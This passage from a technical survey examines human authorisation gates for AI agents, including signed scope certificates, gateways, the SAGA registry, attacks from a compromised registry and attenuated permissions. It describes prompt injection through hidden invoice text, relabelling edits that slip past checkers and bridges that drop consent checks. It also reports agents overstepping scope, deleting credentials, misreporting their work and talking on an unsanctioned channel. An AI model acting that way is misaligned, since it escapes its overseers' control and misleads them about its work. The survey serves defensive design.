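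Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes two commercial systems for human authorisation, relying on the companies' own descriptions. HYPR's AgentPass routes agents through a gateway where they start with no permissions. When an agent attempts a sensitive operation, the gateway prompts the human supervisor to authorise it with a passkey. Proof's x401 lets an outside website that receives an agent's request require evidence of human authorisation. The agent then presents the proposed action to its user, who approves it with a biometric check. A hardware-protected key signs a statement linking the user's verified identity to the terms, and the website can verify that statement independently.

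Both systems record approvals of single actions, but a company could use the same methods for certificates. AgentPass would suit the finance manager, whose employer already knows her. The currency firm has never met her and might want the verified identity that x401 supplies.

Neither method guarantees that she saw the text she signed. A passkey prompt normally shows the website's name, not the document's contents, so a compromised page could display one certificate and send another for signature. The entry recording the text shown does not solve this, because the same page supplies it. Lee and Lee make a similar point about hidden differences between what a reviewer sees on screen and what software reads. Tying the approval to a fingerprint of the file does not remove those differences. The company could reduce the risk by displaying the certificate on a second device running software that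 no agent can change.

### When software drafts the certificate

The Behavior Certificate in A2AS, a framework for security between agents, is a signed list of the tools an agent may call, the data it may touch and the destinations it may reach. Few managers could write the entries for C's scope from memory. In the version sold by the security company Wallarm, software drafts the list from the agent's recent traffic. Wallarm's *Behavior Cert* explains that a person then reviews the list, edits it if necessary and signs it. The product then reports any behaviour that departs from the certificate, but does not necessarily block it. If the customer has turned on the relevant feature, the product also proposes a new blocking rule.

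With a draft based on real traffic, the signer doesn't have to guess, but the agent has to run before anyone has certified it, which an admission gate is meant to prevent. Nelson instead proposes a rehearsal in which the agent attempts the task in a sandbox with no access to real resources. Software records everything the agent tries to reach and turns the record into a draft and a plain-language summary for the user.

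Either way, the draft describes what the agent did, which may not be what it should do. If C had been reading audit notes while working for A, Wallarm's method would list the notes as part of C's normal work. The head of audit might notice, but the finance manager may not know that the notes have nothing to do with A's invoices, and so might well sign.

### Agents that cannot write their own rules

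Lee and Lee analyse this risk in systems that let companies share trade documents under negotiated rules. They allow an agent to draft a rule that will bind agents like itself, but the rule can take effect only if a human approves it. A separate service, which no agent can reach, turns the human's decision into a single-use approval tied to the fingerprint of the exact draft. If anyone alters the draft afterwards, the system will not publish it.

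Their main result concerns M, the published rules together with the vocabulary those rules use. It assumes that:

- publishing is not among the actions available to the agent;
- the system publishes nothing without an approval from the separate service;
- no sequence of the agent's actions can produce such an approval;
- every agreement uses the rules that the data's owner has stored, whatever text the other side sends.

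It follows directly that no sequence of actions by the agent can by itself change M, and that every right the agent holds was in M when the agent received it. Lee and Lee describe this result as shallow by design. It would let C draft certificate 417 but not admit itself. They also tested the last assumption on real data-sharing software. In 12 negotiations, some of them for wider access than the owner had published, three agreements went through, and all three matched the owner's stored rules.

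An agent can still influence what the human approves. Lee and Lee tested 90 possible edits to one agreement by comparing the decisions on 344,512 requests before and after each edit. When published without review, 75 of the edits changed who could see what or weakened a duty such as anonymising names.

Six of the 75 edits did so without changing the rules. The agreement protected fields classed as identities, and these edits moved a field such as the consignee's name into a less sensitive class. That looks like a corrected label to a reviewer. A checker that read only the rules passed all six. Requiring human review for any change of class sends all six to a person, but Lee and Lee have not yet built the central register this needs.

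The same could happen to C. If its certificate allowed it to read "routine ledger fields" and an agent relabelled suppliers' bank details as routine, C could read those details without any change to the certificate or its signature. Certificate 417 should therefore include a fingerprint of any list of definitions its scope depends on, so that a new definition requires a new signature.

The checker can also miss changes to the wording. Another 69 of the 90 edits altered the rules' text and had a real effect. Under a literal reading of the conditions for extra review, the checker missed 33 of them. Under a broader reading it missed none, but it also flagged all 15 edits that made no difference. Lee and Lee constructed the edits themselves, so the results show that such attacks can work but not how common they are. No human reviewers took part, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the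 flagged edits a person would have caught.

### What the signature leaves open

If certificate 417 is valid and the company has kept its list of signers properly, somebody using the finance manager's key agreed to exactly this text. If she signed with a passkey, the device's owner was probably present. The company therefore knows whose decision it was and can ask her to answer for it.

The signature is not evidence that C is safe or accurate. Assessing that requires a quality rating or checks on C's output. Wallarm fairly describes a signed certificate as evidence of declared scope for a review of human oversight under the EU's AI Act, but declaring an agent's scope is only a small part of overseeing it.

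The signature also doesn't show that the signer understood what she agreed to, even if she read it carefully. Suppose the head of audit signs a matching certificate for calls from B, with the same rule that C may send D only the currency, date and amount. The currency firm can still work out which invoices the auditors are looking at, although the rule appears to prevent this by keeping the supplier's name and the caller's identity from D. D has already converted every foreign-currency invoice once for A, so the firm can match the amount and date when they arrive a second time.

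## Where the gate stands and what it must intercept

Certificate 417 restricts access only if some software reads it and blocks a call. When A asks C to check an invoice, that software could run in A's runtime (the program that carries out the steps A's language model outputs), in a gateway that carries traffic between agents, in C itself, or in the registry where A looks C up.

The check needs much the same facts wherever it runs. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) lists the operation that would actually run, the authenticated caller, the resource involved and the permissions that apply. The four places differ in how much of this information is available to the check and whose honesty the company depends on.

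| Place | What the check can observe | What it misses | Whom the company must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's runtime | The exact action, just before it leaves | Who started the chain of calls; anything the agent does outside the runtime | Whoever runs the calling agent |
| Gateway | All traffic sent through it, whichever agent sends it | Traffic on other routes; what the receiver does afterwards | The gateway's operator and whoever controls the network and credentials |
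| Receiver | Every request that reaches it and the data each one touches | Earlier steps in the chain | The receiving agent's owner |
| Registry | Which agent asks to reach which | The messages themselves; calls to an address the caller already has | The registry's operator |

### The calling agent's runtime

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a design in which central services manage the policy, while the checks run inside each agent's own process, in a local proxy, or in a sidecar (a small separate program beside the agent). A proxy or sidecar is a better place for a gate than the agent's own process, because an agent that can write and run code might alter a check that runs there.

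According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), runtime systems often keep a more reliable record of the acting agent than of the chain of delegation behind it. C's runtime can detect that C is about to call D, but it may have no record of whether the job began with A or with B, which determines whether certificate 417 or the head of audit's certificate applies.

Local checks also need a shared record of use. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a local gate for single-use approvals that marks each approval as used in its own database. Wang points out that two gates in different regions with separate databases could both accept a copy of the same approval. For the same reason, a limit shared by several copies of an agent needs a common count.

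### A gateway between agents

A gateway is useful only if agents cannot bypass it. *Mandato* (2026) describes a proxy for MCP traffic that agents connect to as they would to a tool server. The real servers accept connections only from the proxy. A company can add the proxy by changing an address, without altering the agents or the servers.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) uses credentials for the same purpose. A connector, not the agent, holds the credentials for every consequential action and must obtain permission before using them. An agent that finds another network route to the ledger therefore has no credentials to present there.

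*Bounded Agents* (2026) claims that a model cannot get past the gateway by producing different text, because an action the gateway has not allowed never reaches the system behind it. This is true only if that system rejects requests that bypass the gateway, as Mandato's servers do. The Bounded Agents gateway also denies every action when it cannot write to its log. This is safer, but a fault in the log could stop the month-end close.

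Even with a gateway, the receiver needs its own checks. In *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), the gateway decides whether a caller may reach a tool, and the system behind it decides which records the caller may touch. Similarly, the company's gateway could decide whether A may call C, and the ledger could decide which entries C may read.

The company could apply the same gateway to C's calls to D, as long as its network blocks other outgoing connections. It could not follow the invoice any further, because if D passes it to a fifth agent, that call happens inside the currency firm or beyond it.

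### The agent or service that receives the call

A receiver can check every request, whichever route it took, but many check very little. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) contrasts MCP with Android, where the operating system enforces permissions for every app. Each MCP server has to supply its own checks, and some have none. Many others request authorisation once and store the result, tied to the server and the resource but not to the caller. Fewer request it again when a different agent calls. If the ledger's server stored the finance manager's consent without tying it to A, another agent could later use that consent to read the same invoices.

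*AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, points out that an OAuth token does not record the delegation chain behind it. Even a careful receiver may therefore know only its immediate caller. C's token does not show the ledger whether C is working for A or B.

The bigger problem arises when someone else owns the receiving agent. D's check protects the currency firm, so the finance manager can hardly rely on it to keep her invoices away from D.

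### SAGA: a registry that the receiver enforces

A registry can refuse an agent with little overhead because it checks once per introduction instead of once per message. On its own, though, it is easy to bypass. If the registry withheld D's location from C, C could still find D's card on the currency firm's website.

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) gets round this by having the receiver turn away callers that have not been through the registry. It is the fullest implemented example of a gate based on human registration. It was designed for agents on people's own devices, but it could work for A and C roughly as follows.

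1. The administrator who owns C opens an account with the Provider, which is SAGA's central registry. An outside identity service confirms that she is human.
2. She registers C. She creates its keys, including a batch of one-time keys, and signs C's name, device, network address and public keys. The Provider checks her signatures and adds its own.
3. She gives the Provider a contact policy, which lists the agents that may contact C and how many one-time keys each may use.
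4. A asks the Provider for C. If the policy permits A and A has keys left, the Provider sends C's address and a single one-time key, and reduces A's allowance by one.
5. A checks the administrator's signatures and connects to C. It presents the one-time key and the Provider's signature on its own registration, and C verifies both.
6. The two agents compute a shared secret. C uses it to encrypt an access token, which contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and A's long-term public key, and sends the token to A.
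7. A attaches the token to each request. C checks that it issued the token to A, that the token has not expired and that some requests remain.

The shared secret ties the token to this pair of agents. Let o be the secret half of C's one-time key and s the secret half of A's long-term key. The public halves are gᵒ and gˢ, where g is a public number and the exponentiation is easy to do but impractical to reverse. C computes (gˢ)ᵒ and A computes (gᵒ)ˢ. Both get gᵒˢ and derive the encryption key from it. An eavesdropper who has only the public halves cannot derive the key. If another agent steals the finished token, C rejects it because the public key inside is not the thief's.

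When the token expires or runs out of requests, A must request another one-time key from the Provider, which checks the policy again. The owner can therefore limit A's total use of C. With ten one-time keys and ten requests per token, A can make at most 100 requests before it needs the owner to extend its allowance.

### What the owner actually decides

Each rule in the contact policy can name one agent or use a pattern that matches several, such as every calendar agent at a company. If several rules match, the most specific one applies. In an example by Syros and colleagues, one rule gives any agent at a company 25 keys and another gives its calendar agents 10, so a calendar agent gets 10.

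Approving agents by name pattern saves work but weakens the human decision. Whoever registers an agent also chooses its name, so an employee could call a new agent "calendar_agent" and match a rule written before the agent existed. The owner would then have approved the agent without assessing it.

SAGA's policy also controls only who may contact an agent, not whom the agent may contact. As under A2A, nobody on C's side has to approve D. To serve as a gate for composed workflows, SAGA would need a second policy on outgoing contacts, which the Provider could check before releasing D's address.

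### SAGA's tests and measured overhead

Syros and colleagues implemented eight attacks against SAGA. It stopped seven, including attempts to use an expired token, use a token stolen from another agent, impersonate a registered agent and call an agent from outside its contact policy. In the eighth, a malicious agent that the policy permitted used a valid token. SAGA let it in, as designed, and limited the damage only through the token's expiry and request limit.

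They also ran three tasks, each with two agents. Calendar agents found a free half-hour and booked a meeting, email agents gathered expenses from a trip and filed a report, and writing agents with legal and machine-learning expertise produced a blog post. All the agents completed their tasks, although the writing agents only had to save a file under the right name to succeed. The times below are in seconds.

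| Task | Language model | Model's time | Network time | Added by SAGA | SAGA's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.001 | 0.791 | 0.165 | 0.3% |
| Email | GPT-4.1 | 26.862 | 1.319 | 0.165 | 0.6% |
| Writing | Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 363.563 | 1.319 | 0.165 | 0.05% |

The last column follows from the others. Syros and colleagues report under 0.6% for "the fastest calendar task", but that figure matches their email task. The calendar task's share is about half that.

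The figures assume one agent in Asia, the other in Europe and the Provider on the US west coast, with ten requests per token. The distances are modelled: Syros and colleagues sampled round-trip times from existing network measurements and put them into a formula. For m requests and a limit of Q requests per token, the overhead is

(round trip to the Provider + 7 milliseconds of cryptography) × m/Q, with m/Q rounded up.

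The overhead therefore comes mostly from the trip to the Provider, and a larger Q spreads it over more requests. The overhead was typically below 25 milliseconds per request once agents made four or five requests per token. However, a larger Q also lets a compromised agent make more requests before anything stops it.

Registration took the Provider about 0.2 seconds per user or agent and happens only once. None of these times includes waiting for a person, because the owner sets the policy beforehand. They show that the cryptography takes little time compared with the language model, which is probably true of most designs in this field.

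### The assumption that only humans register agents

SAGA assumes that its cryptography and encrypted connections are secure, that agents have public network addresses, and that the network can resist flooding attacks. It also assumes that the Provider follows the protocol, although the Provider may try to learn from the data it sees.

The most important assumption for a human authorisation gate is that only verified humans can register agents. If this is false, an agent could register any number of helpers and give each a permissive policy. SAGA's test of an agent trying to register copies of itself does not show that the assumption is true, because attackers in the tests were assumed to be unable to get past human verification.

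The identity service verifies a user when she opens her account, and she then registers agents by logging in with a passphrase. An agent on her laptop that obtained the passphrase and her signing key could register other agents in her name. SAGA excludes this case by assuming that nobody has compromised her credentials. Requiring a passkey tap for each new agent would make this assumption more plausible.

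An agent can also copy itself without registering the copy. If it hands over its keys and tokens, the copy can do whatever the original could, and the receiver cannot tell the two apart. SAGA limits what the two can do under their shared identity, but the agent's owner would not learn from SAGA that the copy exists.

### When the Provider cannot be trusted

SAGA's design assumes that the Provider behaves correctly. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), co-written by two of SAGA's designers, tests that assumption with 16 attacks from inside a compromised Provider. The compromised Provider could shut users out, leak their data, ignore an owner's attempt to revoke an agent, block permitted contacts and allow forbidden ones. It could also skip the human check and admit agents with no identifiable owner.

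SAGA's receiver offers little protection here. C checks that a caller's one-time key is valid, but it relies on the Provider to have applied the contact policy before handing the key out, so the two checks are not fully independent.

Laws and colleagues tested three main remedies:

- Full replication runs several copies of the Provider, which must agree on each operation. Tolerating f malicious copies takes 3f + 1 copies and a great deal of communication. Throughput for the commonest requests fell to about 1% of ordinary SAGA's, even though the test replicated only the database.
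- Monitoring lets the cloud operator compare the Provider's incoming requests and replies with the changes in its database. It kept about 95% of the throughput and caught every attack in the test after a short delay. It moves trust to the cloud operator and to the records it collects.
- Auditing lets agents' owners send decoy requests with known correct answers, such as a request to contact an agent that the owner has just revoked. It kept about 85% of the throughput.

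The 1% figure measures how many requests a busy registry can handle, rather than the delay to a single task. For a single task spread across continents, full replication added about 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.3 for ordinary SAGA, while the language models took between 8 and 34 seconds. A company might well accept that delay for its most sensitive agents. Laws and colleagues also propose a hybrid in which only those agents use the replicated part of the registry.

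Auditing is weaker than its test results suggest. Suppose that an auditor makes m checks in each cycle of length δ, that the Provider misbehaves with probability α each time, and that a check notices misbehaviour with probability q. The expected time to detection is

δ / (1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ).

In the test, a cycle lasted 15 seconds, three checks were effective, α was 0.3 and q was 1, so the formula gives about 23 seconds. But this estimate holds only if the decoys are a fair sample of everything the Provider does. An insider who wanted only to let one outside agent reach C could treat everyone else correctly, and the decoys would not reveal it. Laws and colleagues skipped the human check in one of their attacks but left that attack out of this test, so there is no measurement of how quickly auditing would detect the failure that matters most to a human gate.

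None of the remedies stops a compromised Provider from copying the data it holds. The head of audit might object to an outside registry for that reason alone, since the registry would have a record of each time B asked to reach C.

### Complete mediation

All of these protections depend on every protected call passing the check, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that a real system needs evidence of where protected requests enter and where their effects leave. With an inventory of those points, one can draw the possible routes as a graph and test whether every path passes through a check. The result holds only for that version of the inventory, so giving C a new tool requires another test.

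The routes by which C might send an invoice to D could include:

- an A2A message;
- a call to D's conversion service, offered as an MCP tool;
- an ordinary web request from a script that C has written;
- an email to the currency firm;
- a file in a folder that both firms can open.

A gate on A2A traffic covers only the A2A message. Even a gate that refuses everything by default does not block operations that bypass it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) explains that the default refusal applies only to operations that reach the check. UPA recommends an audit that lists every path by which an agent could change something outside its boundary.

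Bhadane and colleagues prove a guarantee about their own system, but they assume complete interception, noting that "no layer can intervene on what it never sees." The guarantee covers only the actions that engineers have registered. Retries go back through the check, background programs must either use it or be recorded as uncovered, and administrators' emergency access is logged.

About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, during the Hugging Face incident that AGNTCY cites, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The incident did not test a participation gate, but it illustrates that a gate governs only the channels it covers.

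### How a consent check can disappear between protocols

Even if a company knows about every route, a check can be lost where two routes join. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) examines bridges, programs that take requests in one agent protocol and pass them on in another. Suppose one protocol requires C to get the finance manager's consent before sending an invoice to D, and another does not. If C sends the request through a bridge to the second protocol, D receives the invoice and nobody asks the manager, even though both protocols worked as specified. Zheng and Zhang class this as a confused deputy problem, with the bridge as the deputy.

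Zheng and Zhang found the problem by model checking. They wrote simplified versions of the protocols as sets of states and permitted steps, then used software to explore every state that a small system could reach. When a state broke a security property, the software produced the sequence of steps that led there. Across five models of combined protocols, 20 of the 21 properties failed. They report that examining each protocol separately would have revealed none of these failures.

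That count comes from small models, with two or three agents and two capabilities, that depend on how people interpreted the specifications, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems fail. No protocol in the study sets security rules for bridges, which probably explains why nearly everything failed. The models don't cover a system where the company has put its own check on the bridge. Zheng and Zhang describe the findings as preliminary and have yet to publish the full traces or confirm the failures on running software. The consent example is still convincing, because it needs only one protocol that requires consent and another that doesn't.

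In that example, the company could check calls at a point both routes share, such as its outgoing connection to the currency firm. Limits on what an agent may do with a task are harder to carry from one route to the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects mature systems to use A2A between agents and MCP for tools, and says the main task is to apply the limits of an A2A delegation to the MCP calls that follow. For example, A sends C an invoice over A2A, and C then reads the ledger over MCP. Certificate 417 lets C read only the entry for that invoice, so whatever checks the ledger request needs information on which invoice A sent.

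C could attach that information itself, but if hidden text from a supplier had misled C, it might attach the wrong invoice. A gateway could attach it instead, but if C was working for A and B at the same time, the gateway might be unable to match each request to the right one. Starting a fresh copy of C for each task, with credentials for that task alone, could solve this. The agents in SAGA's tests started afresh for each task and shared no history. If a separate copy handled A's invoice, the gateway could tie every ledger request from that copy to the one entry that certificate 417 allows.

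## Yes-or-no admission compared with narrowly scoped permission

Tying each copy of C to one ledger entry requires a lot of supporting infrastructure. A company could avoid most of it by deciding only whether C may take part, and letting C use anything its credentials give it access to.

Certificate 417 is a scoped permission because it names operations and data as well as an agent. A yes-or-no version would keep the signer, C's fingerprint and the dates, but drop the callers, the scope and the limit on further delegation. Suppose agent x asks to perform operation o on resource r. Under yes-or-no admission, the gate allows the request if x is on the list of admitted agents, regardless of o and r. Under scoped permission, the gate allows it only if a single grant covers x, o and r together and any conditions in that grant hold at the time.

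A plain yes lets C do whatever its standing credentials and the ledger's rules allow, because the gate adds no limits of its own.

### The case for a single question

An auditor can check a yes-or-no system by reading a list of names. If the company has admitted 50 agents, the list has 50 entries. If each agent had a dozen scoped grants instead, the list would have 600 entries, and the auditor would also have to work out what the grants allow in combination.

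The signer is also more likely to be able to answer the question. The finance manager may know whether the currency firm has a contract, who runs it and whether it competes with her company, but she probably doesn't know whether a tax check needs a supplier's payment terms. Any refusal also comes before the work starts, when somebody can deal with it, so the gate won't stop C halfway through the month-end close.

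Refusing by default is an improvement on A2A, but it isn't a reason to choose yes-or-no admission over narrowly scoped permission, because a scoped gate can also refuse by default.

Scoping is also difficult because a task may have no single narrowest grant, meaning one that is enough to finish the task and is included in every other grant that is enough. For example, if C can find a supplier's tax number in either the supplier register or the contract archive, permission to read either one is enough. Neither permission includes the other, so there is no narrowest grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found this for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to data in Microsoft's office products, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's equivalent tables. In these cases, the competing grants always allowed different operations.

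Ranking the candidate grants by level of risk often fails to separate them. On Microsoft's own scale, a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where software offers an operation) has the same level as one that reaches 11. Somebody therefore has to choose among the candidates, and least privilege doesn't determine which one is right. This is a reason not to treat scope as something software can simply calculate, but a much weaker reason to reject limits altogether, because either grant in the tax-number case is far narrower than everything C can reach.

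### The case for limits

Agents overstep even when nobody is attacking them. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents received the same casual request to tidy up a folder of five files. The request justified deleting two junk files, but three of the agents also deleted a backup of login credentials. A yes-or-no gate would have admitted all four agents. Permission to delete only the junk files would have saved the backup, although somebody would have had to identify those files first.

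*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studied agents on shared infrastructure whose permissions exceeded their assigned jobs. Agents overstepped only when the forbidden option was in their list of possible actions. Giving them a competitive objective led them to overstep, and telling them what they stood to gain made this worse. Some newer models declined to overstep, but not reliably, and for reasons other than the limits of the job. Enforcement outside the model removed the harm from overstepping but did not stop agents from misreporting their own state while staying within scope. Limits on C's access would likewise not prevent it from claiming to have checked an invoice it had skipped.

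Limits also vary in how closely they fit the task. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues contrast permission to use a bank's "transfer" operation with permission to transfer $100 to Bob in *PAuth*. OAuth normally grants the whole operation, so an agent sent to pay Bob could pay anyone. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue for deciding on each action rather than granting broad trust at the start.

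### One task in numbers

Suppose the company's ledger holds 40,000 invoices, and C's standing credentials let it read, change and delete any of them. If each action on each invoice counts as one record-operation, a plain yes from the finance manager permits 40,000 × 3 = 120,000 record-operations. For November's close, A needs C to check the tax on 312 invoices. A grant to read those invoices permits 312 record-operations, or about 0.26% of the total.

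Suppose a supplier hides text in an invoice telling C to replace the bank details on every invoice it can find. C could alter all 40,000 under the plain yes, but none under the narrow grant. Even with the narrow grant, it could still put the contents of 312 invoices where they don't belong or return the wrong tax.

The counts are crude because reading a coffee receipt counts the same as deleting the company's largest invoice. Weighting each operation on a record by the harm it could do would change the ratio, but the narrow grant could not come out as more harmful than the broad one, because the broad grant includes everything the narrow one permits.

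### The 313th invoice

One of the 312 documents is a credit note correcting an October invoice. C has to read the original invoice to work out the tax, but A did not send it, and the gate blocks C's access to it.

If C stops and reports the problem, the work is only delayed, but C may not stop. *Permission Denied* (2026) adapted an existing test for coding agents by having the operating system restrict their network access, files and privileges without telling them. Agents that ran into the restrictions tended to carry on until they timed out or produced a wrong solution. C might similarly guess October's tax rate and report that it had checked all 312 documents, and A would have no reason to doubt the report. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) is a benchmark for agents in a related position, whose permissions limit the evidence they can retrieve.

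To let C read the original, the finance manager could sign an extension if she is awake, but frequent requests of this kind lead to approval fatigue. A could also send C the October invoice, because certificate 417 lets C read the entry for whatever invoice A sends. That is quick, but anyone who misleads A can then widen C's access.

Or the manager could have signed a rule in advance allowing C to read any invoice that one of the 312 documents corrects. If each corrects at most one, C may read at most 624 invoices, about 0.5% of the 120,000. The gate should identify the corrected invoice from the link recorded in the ledger, not from the supplier's own text, and require both documents to come from the same supplier. Otherwise, a supplier could cite a competitor's invoice and have C read it.

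Well-scoped permission doesn't ensure that the information behind a task is current. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes an agent preparing a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's medicines, in a case where the permission system could allow every call. Similarly, if A drew up its list of 312 before a late correction arrived, C would read only what it was allowed to read and still get the tax wrong.

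### Authority that can only shrink

Nobody could write a separate grant by hand for every agent and task. Attenuation lets one agent derive a grant for another from what it already holds. If A holds the set of permissions P(A) and passes some of them to C, which passes some to D, the rule is

P(D) ⊆ P(C) ⊆ P(A).

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) traces narrowly scoped permission to object capabilities, which come from operating systems research. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. The holder can create a weaker capability for someone else, but not a stronger one.

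This addresses the cause of the confused deputy problem. The supplier's trick relied on C's standing right to read the audit notes. Suppose C had no standing rights, and A had to give it a capability for each item it should read. A has no capability for the audit notes, so it could not give C one, however the supplier worded the invoice.

Macaroons brought attenuation to ordinary credentials. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without being able to remove the earlier ones. The ledger's server holds a secret key k and uses a function called a MAC, which computes a fingerprint that depends on a key:

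t₀ = MAC(k, identifier)

t₁ = MAC(t₀, "November invoices only")

t₂ = MAC(t₁, "read only")

The server gives A the identifier and t₀. A adds the two caveats without contacting the server and passes C the identifier, the caveats and t₂. When C presents them, the server recalculates the chain from k, compares the result with t₂ and tests each caveat. To remove "read only", C would need t₁, which it cannot compute from t₂.

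Tallam applies the same principle to the whole chain of agents behind a request. The request can do only what every agent in the chain is permitted to do, and expired permissions don't count. If A may read and change the ledger, and C may read the ledger and the audit notes, a request from A through C can only read the ledger. The supplier's trick therefore fails even though nobody has written a rule about audit notes. In Tallam's trials, the software narrowed permissions correctly every time, and decisions took a few millionths of a second. Tallam argues that the architecture's guarantees hold in general but does not formally prove them.

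A delegation graph shows agents as points and each grant of authority from one agent to another as an arrow. Surapani and colleagues point out that these arrows can branch and merge. For example, if agent C receives authority from both A and B, two paths merge at C, and the gate has to work out each path separately.

Attenuation only limits an agent relative to whoever delegated to it. If A had all 120,000 record-operations, it could pass on 119,999 and still follow the rule. Attenuation also doesn't limit the combined effect of many permitted steps, even when that effect is harmful. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such accumulation as one of the field's two main gaps, along with enforcement while agents run.

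### InterSAGE's narrowing chain

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose attenuation between agents that meet at runtime, including agents from different organisations. For C it would work like this:

1. C's developer declares the permissions that the program may need.
2. The company's administrator selects some of them.
3. A central registry checks that the selection lies within the declaration, and signs it as C's maximum, S(C).
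4. When A calls C, trusted software verifies both agents' signed records and intersects their maxima. It then applies any policy that C has about its callers.

The permissions for the session are

S(session) = S(policy) ∩ S(A) ∩ S(C).

Suppose A may at most read and change the ledger and send email, while C may at most read the ledger, read the audit notes and query a database of tax rates. The only permission they share is reading the ledger, so hidden text in an invoice cannot get C to read the audit notes for A.

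Taken literally, the formula also removes C's access to the tax-rate database, which may be the reason A called C. The company could add that permission to A's maximum permissions, but A would then hold a permission it never uses itself. Intersection works better when two agents share the same resources than when a generalist calls a specialist.

The intersection is also only as precise as the permission names. InterSAGE gives the example of "fs.read", permission to read files. If A and C both hold this permission, the intersection includes it but does not distinguish the ledger from the audit notes.

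An agent can create a helper under the same rule. The helper's permissions must lie within its parent's, it must belong to the same organisation, and its record may not outlast the parent's. C therefore could not create D this way, because D belongs to another firm and would need its own signed maximum.

Zou and colleagues claim that a badly written policy can deny legitimate access but can never grant more than the signed maximum, because adding a permission would mean forging a signature. The claim depends on an honest registry and on the trusted software that holds each agent's keys, and it does not cover whether the administrator chose a sensible maximum. The administrator logs in with a verified account, but the registry signs the maximum, so this signature is weaker evidence of a human decision than the finance manager's own signature on certificate 417. Zou and colleagues present InterSAGE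 as a positioning paper and leave detailed proofs and performance tests for later.

### Tracing authority back to a person

InterSAGE's session formula includes two agents and a policy, but not the person the agents are working for. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), by two researchers at Huawei, proposes a design in which an agent can act only under a user's delegation, which it may subdivide for other agents.

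They build on relationship-based access control, in which software stores permissions as links in a graph. For instance, the finance manager may belong to the finance team, which may view the ledger. The test

Check(u, ℓ, o)

is true if user u has relation ℓ to object o, either directly or through such links. The Huawei design lays further links for delegation and scope over the company's existing graph, without rewriting the rules already there. For C to read an invoice in A's task:

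- links must lead from the finance manager to A and from A to C;
- the invoice must fall within the scope, which narrows along the chain;
- any conditions on the delegation must hold at that moment, such as an expiry time or a requirement that the agent is inside the company's network;
- the company's existing rules must allow the access as well.

In the invented company, agent C cannot read the audit notes when it works for A, because that chain starts with the finance manager, who has no right to them. C can read them when it works for B, because that chain starts with the head of audit. An OAuth token's contents stay fixed after a server issues it, whereas the graph lets software check the conditions again at each request.

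A grant that starts from a person's permissions can still be broad. The finance manager may read, change and delete all 40,000 invoices, so most of the restriction has to come from the scope. Ibrahim and Li prefer to limit the resources an agent can reach, because agents do too many different things for anyone to list every allowed action. A grant that limited C to the 312 invoices but allowed all three of the manager's operations would permit 936 record-operations, including 312 deletions. For a task as simple as a tax check, it is worth naming the allowed operation too.

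The paper offers two proofs. The first is of preservation, meaning that the overlay leaves the underlying policy intact. The second is of soundness for agents' authorisation, meaning that the software allows an agent's request only where a valid delegation and scope justify it. Like InterSAGE's guarantee, soundness takes the delegation as given, so if the finance manager delegates too much authority, the system will still allow requests that use it.

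Ibrahim and Li also measured the latency the overlay adds, using large synthetic permission graphs. This is a reasonable test of how lookups scale, but a real company's graph may have a different shape, and lookup time doesn't include waiting for a person to delegate permission.

### Separate grants for "find" and "delete"

Suppose the finance manager asks an agent to find duplicate invoices, show them to her and delete the one she picks. Nobody knows at the start which invoice she will pick, so a single grant for the whole task would have to let the agent read and delete any of the 40,000 invoices. That is 80,000 record-operations, two for each invoice.

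Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, would split the task. Their software derives a short-lived certificate from the user's request. Unlike certificate 417, no person signs it. The first certificate, for finding duplicates, allows reading and summarising. Once the manager has chosen an invoice and confirmed the deletion, the software issues a second certificate for deleting that one record. Together, the two certificates permit 40,001 record-operations.

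When the agent receives permission matters more than how much it receives in total. While it searches, it reads thousands of documents that suppliers wrote, any of which could contain a hidden instruction, but it does not yet have permission to delete anything. By the time it can delete, the certificate names a single invoice, so an attempt to delete a different one fails the check.

Two further rules protect the certificates. The software derives them only from the user's own authenticated message, so text in an attachment cannot widen one. A certificate can also only narrow the company's standing policy:

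P(session) ⪯ P(static),

where ⪯ means "allows no more than". If the manager asks for a summary, the software hides the bulk-export tool from the agent and refuses the call if the agent names the tool anyway. The finding in *Permitted but Unauthorized* that agents overstepped only towards options on their list gives some reason to think that hiding a tool helps.

Zhu and Wang distinguish two guarantees. An agent can never exceed the standing policy, even if the software misreads the request, but it stays within the request only if the software has read it correctly. In a comparison using correct certificates prepared in advance, their measure of exposure to unsafe tools and actions fell from 1 to 0.

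When the system included language models, it executed no unsafe actions in 306 trials on 34 synthetic tasks. It still accepted unsafe authority at a rate of about 9% to 27%, but only in unexecuted drafts, which someone has to review. Tighter processing removed the unsafe drafts but made the system substantially less useful. Zhu and Wang conclude that the precision of the certificates is the main remaining problem.

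### When a model works out what a task needs

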